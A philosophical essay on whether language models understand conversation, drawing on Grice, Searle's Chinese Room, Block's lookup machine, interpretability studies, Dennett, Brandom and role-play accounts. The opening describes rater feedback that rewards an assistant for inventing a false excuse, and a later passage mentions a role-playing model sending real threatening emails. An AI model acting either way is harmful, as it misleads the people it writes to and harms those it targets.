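Suppose an assistant answers invitations for a user whose calendar is empty but who doesn't want to go, and raters compare two drafts: "Sorry, I have an exam tomorrow" and "Sorry, I don't feel like it." Raters who can't see the calendar will probably choose the exam because it sounds kinder, and training will then reward the same false excuse that imitation produced. A rater who can see the calendar could reject that excuse. The user knows more than the calendar shows, but might well prefer the exam too.

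## Would knowing the reasons amount to understanding the conversation?

Li's argument ends with the claim that a system that doesn't know why people say things doesn't understand the conversation. Whether that is true depends on what understanding requires, and people use the word for at least four abilities. In the party exchange they are:

- Prediction: giving B's actual reply a high probability.
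- Explanation: saying why B gave that reply, for example that B has to revise tonight.
- Recognition: grasping that B wants A to conclude that B isn't coming.
- Having reasons of one's own: replying, as B does, because of something one believes and wants.

A program can predict replies from counts of past replies alone, and it would do equally well if someone had replaced each word with its own number. The counts don't explain why an exam is a reason to stay in.

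A flatmate who hears only B's end of a phone call may know why B said something without recognizing what B was doing by saying it. The flatmate can correctly explain that B mentioned the exam because B needs the evening for revision, but can't tell whether B has just turned down a party, a shift at work or a request to babysit. A program that could read B's calendar but not A's question would be in the same position.

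Recognizing what a reply means doesn't require having reasons of one's own. A host could use a program that sorts replies to an invitation into "coming" and "not coming". It might sort every message correctly, including "I have to work", even though it never replies to anyone and has no plans for the evening.

People can also recognise what a speaker intends but be wrong about why they say it, as A is if B is really avoiding the host. Few people would say that A had failed to understand the conversation, which is already a problem for Li's last step.

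### What a listener has to recognise

Grice argues in *Meaning* (1957) that to mean that something is so, a speaker must intend the audience to believe it at least partly because they recognize that intention. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to suspect that man, but hasn't told the detective anything. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this, but the head would convince her anyway.

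Grice finds the missing element by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would make him suspicious only if he took it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. On Grice's analysis, a speaker means something when they intend to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention.

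If B left a revision timetable where A would find it, A might conclude that B isn't coming, but B wouldn't have told A so. When B answers A's question by mentioning the exam, A draws that conclusion largely because A sees that B wants A to draw it.

The listener therefore has to work out what effect the speaker intends and treat that intention as a reason. Grice imagines a person who blushes whenever he recognises that a certain grunt is supposed to make him blush. The grunt means nothing, because recognising the intention causes the blush without giving him a reason for it. A catering program that takes one guest off the total whenever it reads the word "exam" is like the blusher. But A would stop relying on B's refusals after B had twice refused and then turned up.

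Grice adds that only the speaker's primary intention belongs to what the speaker means. If I tell a man something to get him to act, what I want him to do is not part of my meaning. B's wish to avoid the host is also a further aim, so A can fully understand what B meant without knowing about it. On this analysis, Li's last step is false if "why" refers to everything that led B to speak, but much more plausible if it refers only to the effect B intended and the general background A needs to work out that effect.

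On Grice's analysis, a speaker must also intend to affect someone's beliefs and intend the listener to recognise this. Grice didn't think that speakers plan this consciously, and explicit intentions are rare. We normally assume that people intend to convey what their words usually convey, and we use the context where there is doubt. If a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, for example, we can tell that he doesn't want a bicycle pump. Anyone can apply the same criteria to a chatbot's message and arrive at an intention. But Grice used them to decide which intention a speaker had, assuming that there was one, and it is disputed whether a chatbot has any intention at all.

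### Words without an intention behind them

If a chatbot writes "Sorry, I can't make Paul's party" without intending anything, its words may still be about Paul. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) defends this possibility with the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1970s theory of names. According to Kripke, a name refers to someone through a chain of use that leads back to when that person first received the name. The speaker can therefore know very little about the person. Someone who can say only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" still refers to Feynman when using his name.

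Bender and Koller's octopus had only marks, but the castaways used those marks to talk about real things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this kind of history may be enough to connect a language model's words to the world. One difficulty is that Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as whoever they learned it from. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two responses in their survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Koch holds that a model's design, which makes it continue established patterns of use, takes the place of this intention. Pepp drops the requirement and allows mechanical repetition to pass on a name's reference.

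Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy accept Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but object to extending it to language in general. As internalists, they look for the meaning of most words in the speaker's mind rather than in links to outside objects. In the chatbot's message, a chain of use can connect "Paul" to Paul, but there is no object for "sorry" to refer to. Even if every word did refer, this would settle only what the message is about, since a chatbot can refer to a real exam while falsely claiming to be taking it.

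Lederman and Mahowald ask in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) whether a model's words, like those in a library's books, have meaning only because people wrote the originals. This view fits copied conversation, since a library can contain a conversation about wanting to go to a party without wanting to go to one. But language models also seem to introduce new names, for instance for the parts of a picture they have composed from typed characters, and no earlier user could have passed those names on. Lederman and Mahowald therefore allow that a model has beliefs and intentions if attributing them gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour.

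### Background knowledge in the Chinese Room

The best-known argument against machine understanding concerns a program that already had the kind of knowledge Li found missing from transcripts. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale gave a program information about what usually happens in restaurants, so that it could answer questions about things a story left out. If a man in a story ordered a hamburger, found it burned to a crisp and stormed out without paying, a program of this kind could answer that he didn't eat it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that the program understood nothing of the story.

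Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which ones to pass out in return. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he passes out answers. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but Searle doesn't understand a word of the Chinese, including the script, which contains the unstated knowledge about restaurants. He concludes that no computer could understand Chinese merely by running a program, because he has everything the program could give a computer.

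Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the man would share any understanding the system had. Suppose a clerk memorises the rules for an encrypted payroll and calculates a colleague's wage without realising that the numbers are wages. The clerk has still calculated a wage. Likewise, the man's ignorance doesn't prove that the system understands nothing. Searle can fairly respond that the critics' only evidence that it does understand is its good answers, and he and the critics disagree about whether good answers are enough.

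Others suggested putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the man in the room would just receive more symbols, some from the camera, without knowing where they came from. Searle would presumably say the same about a chatbot with access to someone's calendar.

Searle's argument applies to every program, whether programmers wrote it by hand or trained it on transcripts, explanations or rewards, so it is of little use to a critic of copying. If Searle is right, the feedback and questions that Li recommended would add no more understanding than imitation does. Searle accepted that a machine could understand, since he regarded people as machines, but he thought it would need the causal powers of a brain as well as a program.

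### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that bears more directly on copied conversation. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the judge's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on.

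The machine replies sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and who seems brilliant until someone discovers his method.

If the judge asked about a party, the machine could mention an exam, and if the judge then asked which subject, it could say chemistry. Both replies would fit the conversation, but the only reasons for them would be those of the people who compiled the list. So sensible conversation doesn't guarantee that the system producing it understands anything, even if the judge spends the whole hour looking for mistakes.

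One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block has a reply that is good against a definition. He says the machine only has to be logically possible, because the theory he is attacking defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly.

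The objection has more force when the question is how an actual system works. A table would need 10¹⁵ entries for the judge's opening remark alone, or a thousand for every internal number in a model with a trillion of them. A model that replies sensibly to most new remarks can't be looking each of them up. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only so much and also produce text that was not in their training data.

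*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion for a different reason, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Most people who learn how the machine works find its inner processes relevant to whether it is intelligent, but Block admitted he could not say what kind of processing intelligence requires.

### What a network may have instead of a table

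Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw a partial answer from research on the inner workings of language models. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, they start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence.

A reader with conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing, treating "exam", "finals" and "my chemistry paper" as closely related. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The pattern was therefore helping to produce the model's words.

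Beckmann and Queloz use "state-of-the-world understanding" to mean representing facts and tracking changes. If B writes an hour later that the exam has moved to Friday, a reader with this understanding will reconsider whether B is coming. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Because a single move can flip several discs, the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. But researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's internal numbers almost perfectly. When they changed the internal record of a square, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

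A list of moves omits the board much as a transcript omits the speakers' surroundings, so the experiment is strong evidence that an imitator can reconstruct something missing from its training data. But unlike the moves in Othello, which completely determine the board, B's words don't determine whether B likes the host.

Principled understanding means finding a rule that connects many facts. In one experiment, a small network learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 plus 71 makes 13. It first memorised the examples and failed on new sums, but after about 10,000 passes through the examples it got nearly all new ones right. Researchers found that it was converting the numbers to angles and adding them. Training had penalised large internal numbers, which pushed the network to replace its memorised table with a compact rule.

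Block's machine never makes this change. In conversation, the corresponding rule might be that an obligation at the time of an event is a reason to miss it, whether the obligation is an exam, a night shift or caring for a sick child. But arithmetic is much more regular than excuses, so a network that finds a rule for arithmetic may not find one for excuses.

The same network can also use both rules and shortcuts. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board, perhaps because shortcuts work well enough when few squares are left. Later studies that Millière and Buckner discuss suggest that even its board consists of many local and sometimes conflicting rules. A chatbot might similarly use a general rule to recognize one refusal, then answer the next with "good luck" because that phrase often follows "exam". Whether it understands would then vary from reply to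 reply.

### Interpreting a system and holding it to its word

Block, like Beckmann and Queloz, looks inside the system. Daniel Dennett thought this was usually unnecessary. In his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, he described a strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. If the strategy works reliably and in detail, Dennett held, the thing really has those beliefs and desires. He was willing to count a thermostat as a very simple case. Searle thought that attributing beliefs to thermostats was enough to refute a theory.

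If a chatbot copies the exam excuse at random, treating it as a student soon leads to wrong predictions. Someone who does so will correctly predict that it can name a subject. They will also expect it to refuse every other invitation for tonight, but in a new conversation it will probably accept. An assistant that reads its user's calendar refuses them all, and accepts again if the exam is removed from the calendar, so it makes sense to say that it believes the user has an exam. Block's machine is the difficult case for Dennett, because treating it as Aunt Bertha would successfully predict its replies for the whole hour.

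Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", a much bolder claim than most interpreters of chatbots make. People say, and mean literally, that ChatGPT answered their question. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever treat such everyday judgements as good initial evidence. They then argue that nobody can answer a question without the beliefs and intentions that make the answer a coherent act, so the same judgements are evidence that ChatGPT has those too. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Cappelen and Dever's conclusion and disputes it.

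Cappelen and Dever's argument is weakest in its starting evidence. A recorded announcement can answer a caller's question about opening hours without believing anything, so they need a richer sense of "answer" from the beginning. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees with them that traditional philosophy of language builds in assumptions about human beings, but it also holds that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human. Readers who invent a cork to make sense of a remark about wine will just as easily invent beliefs to make sense of what a chatbot says.

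Robert Brandom sets a different standard in *Making It Explicit* (1994), where he argues that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Others may rely on what you said and pass it on, and you have to give reasons for it if they challenge you. On his account, understanding a claim means being able to keep track of what follows from it, what it rules out and what would justify it. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't understand the word, because it doesn't infer that a red thing is coloured and not green.

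When B mentions the exam, A is entitled to tell the host that B is busy. B can't say a minute later that the exams finished last week without taking something back. If A meets B at another party that evening, B owes A an explanation. A chatbot may be good at following what a claim implies. It can keep a story consistent and apologise when the user finds a contradiction. But B's apology matters because A will trust B less next time, whereas a chatbot without a memory of the conversation starts the next one with no record of the contradiction.

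So a system's answerability depends on the arrangements around it as well as on its training. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect advice about bereavement fares from the chatbot on its website, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Beckmann and Queloz mention a less demanding view, on which a system can apply a concept correctly or incorrectly as long as people can assess its use. Language models plausibly meet that condition, but Brandom also requires speakers to do some of the assessing themselves.

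### People who misreport their reasons

Requiring speakers to know what really caused their words would be too strict. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know this. In one study, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned the stockings' position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

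In another study, students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, they were more likely than other students to say Tide. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read about a study guessed much the same causes as its participants reported. They concluded that participants often relied on common beliefs about what makes people do things, rather than observing their own minds.

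Those common beliefs are general background, and text is full of them. A model that learned them could explain B's refusal just as B would, and both explanations could be wrong. Their agreement would show that the model had learned how people explain their own behavior, but it would be poor evidence about why B refused.

The studies don't show that people never know their reasons. A shopper who chose a pair because the knit seemed finer may have reported that correctly, even if the pair's position made it seem finer. And B usually knows whether there is an exam tomorrow. But if understanding required people to explain accurately what caused their own remarks, much human conversation would not count as understanding. Brandom's standard avoids this problem, because a shopper can defend a choice, or withdraw it on learning that the stockings are identical, without knowing what caused it.

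### Playing a student

The copied exam excuse is false if the chatbot is speaking about itself, but unremarkable as a character's line in a play. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend thinking of dialogue systems as playing characters. The system continues the conversation as a certain kind of character would, and users can talk about what the character believes and wants without attributing those beliefs and desires to the system.

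An actor normally plays one character with a settled past. They argue that a language model is better described as keeping open a range of characters that all fit the conversation so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has chosen an object, but a model can say the same and answer every question consistently without having chosen anything. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the model may name a different object each time, all compatible with its earlier answers.

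The same test distinguishes B from a chatbot with B's excuse. If someone asked B which subject the exam was in, then rewound the conversation and asked again, B would say chemistry every time. The chatbot might say chemistry, then history, then law, because there is no real exam. A chatbot with a written profile would pass, as would one that privately recorded its choice before the game began, so failing the test shows that a chatbot hasn't committed to an answer, not that language models can never do so. Shanahan and colleagues also deny that a hidden player with its own aims is behind the characters. They warn that the characters can still do harm, because a system that plays a vengeful character and can send emails may send real threats.

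An assistant that refuses an invitation because it has found an exam in the calendar is doing more than repeating what a student would say, but the user is the one who has the exam and wants to pass it. Whether the assistant also has reasons of its own depends on what it is trying to achieve. Millière and Buckner discuss Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it learns to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Some systems built on language models arguably meet this condition. Butlin thinks desires require more, including a coherent set of goals that the system acquired through learning, and most such systems pursue goals that their designers specified. Agency, desires and understanding, in any of the senses discussed here, do not by themselves settle whether a system has experiences.

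Understanding a conversation may not require having reasons of one's own. When a human secretary writes "I'm afraid she has an exam tomorrow" on someone's instructions, the secretary has no exam and may not care about the party. The secretary still understands the invitation, knows that the message will count as a refusal, and can correct it if the exam moves to Friday.
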